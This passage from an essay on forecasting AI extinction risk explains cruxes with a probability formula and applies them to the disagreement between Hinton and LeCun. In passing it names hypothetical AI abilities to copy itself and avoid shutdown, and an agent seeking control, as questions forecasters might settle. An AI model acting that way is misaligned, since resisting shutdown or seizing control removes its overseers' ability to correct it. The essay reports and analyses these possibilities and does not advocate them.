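Adversarial collaboration has had somewhat better results in other fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had tried it reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and 41 per cent called it complicated. They rarely gave up a theory, but many understood better when it applied. They could usually run an experiment together, which is impossible for the question of human extinction.

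### Naming in advance what would change your mind

A crux has a simple mathematical form. If X is the catastrophe and C is an event that might happen first, then

P(X) = P(C) × P(X | C) + [1 − P(C)] × P(X | not C)

In one example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a worried specialist gives the catastrophe a 25 per cent chance and C a 20 per cent chance. The specialist's estimate for the catastrophe falls to 6.2 per cent if C happens and rises to 29.7 per cent if it doesn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the two estimates average to the original 25 per cent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). C is a good crux for this person because the estimate depends so much on whether C happens.

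One of the best cruxes the groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would report by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Settling that question was expected to narrow the gap between the middle pair of forecasters by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own colleagues would change their minds.

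The first step for Hinton and LeCun would be to sort their disagreements by type. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, does this for conversations about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, dividing the premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Under that scheme, Hinton and LeCun's disagreement over what "understand" means is definitional, and their disagreement over whether a capable agent will seek control is causal. Of the two, only the answer to the causal question could change either man's view on extinction.

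LeCun would find it harder than Hinton to name a reasonably likely event that would raise his estimate of extinction much, because his estimate is so low. The chance he gives the event can't be more than his current estimate divided by the estimate he would hold if the event happened. If he puts extinction at 0.01 per cent and says that some event would raise that to 10 per cent, he must give the event a chance of at most one in a thousand.

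The attack on Hugging Face left LeCun unworried. That is consistent if he had expected something like it, but an attack he had thought nearly impossible should have shaken him. He doesn't seem to have given a probability beforehand, so outsiders can't tell which he believed. Hinton's view is similarly hard to check, because he hasn't said how many years without a disaster would lower his estimate of the risk.
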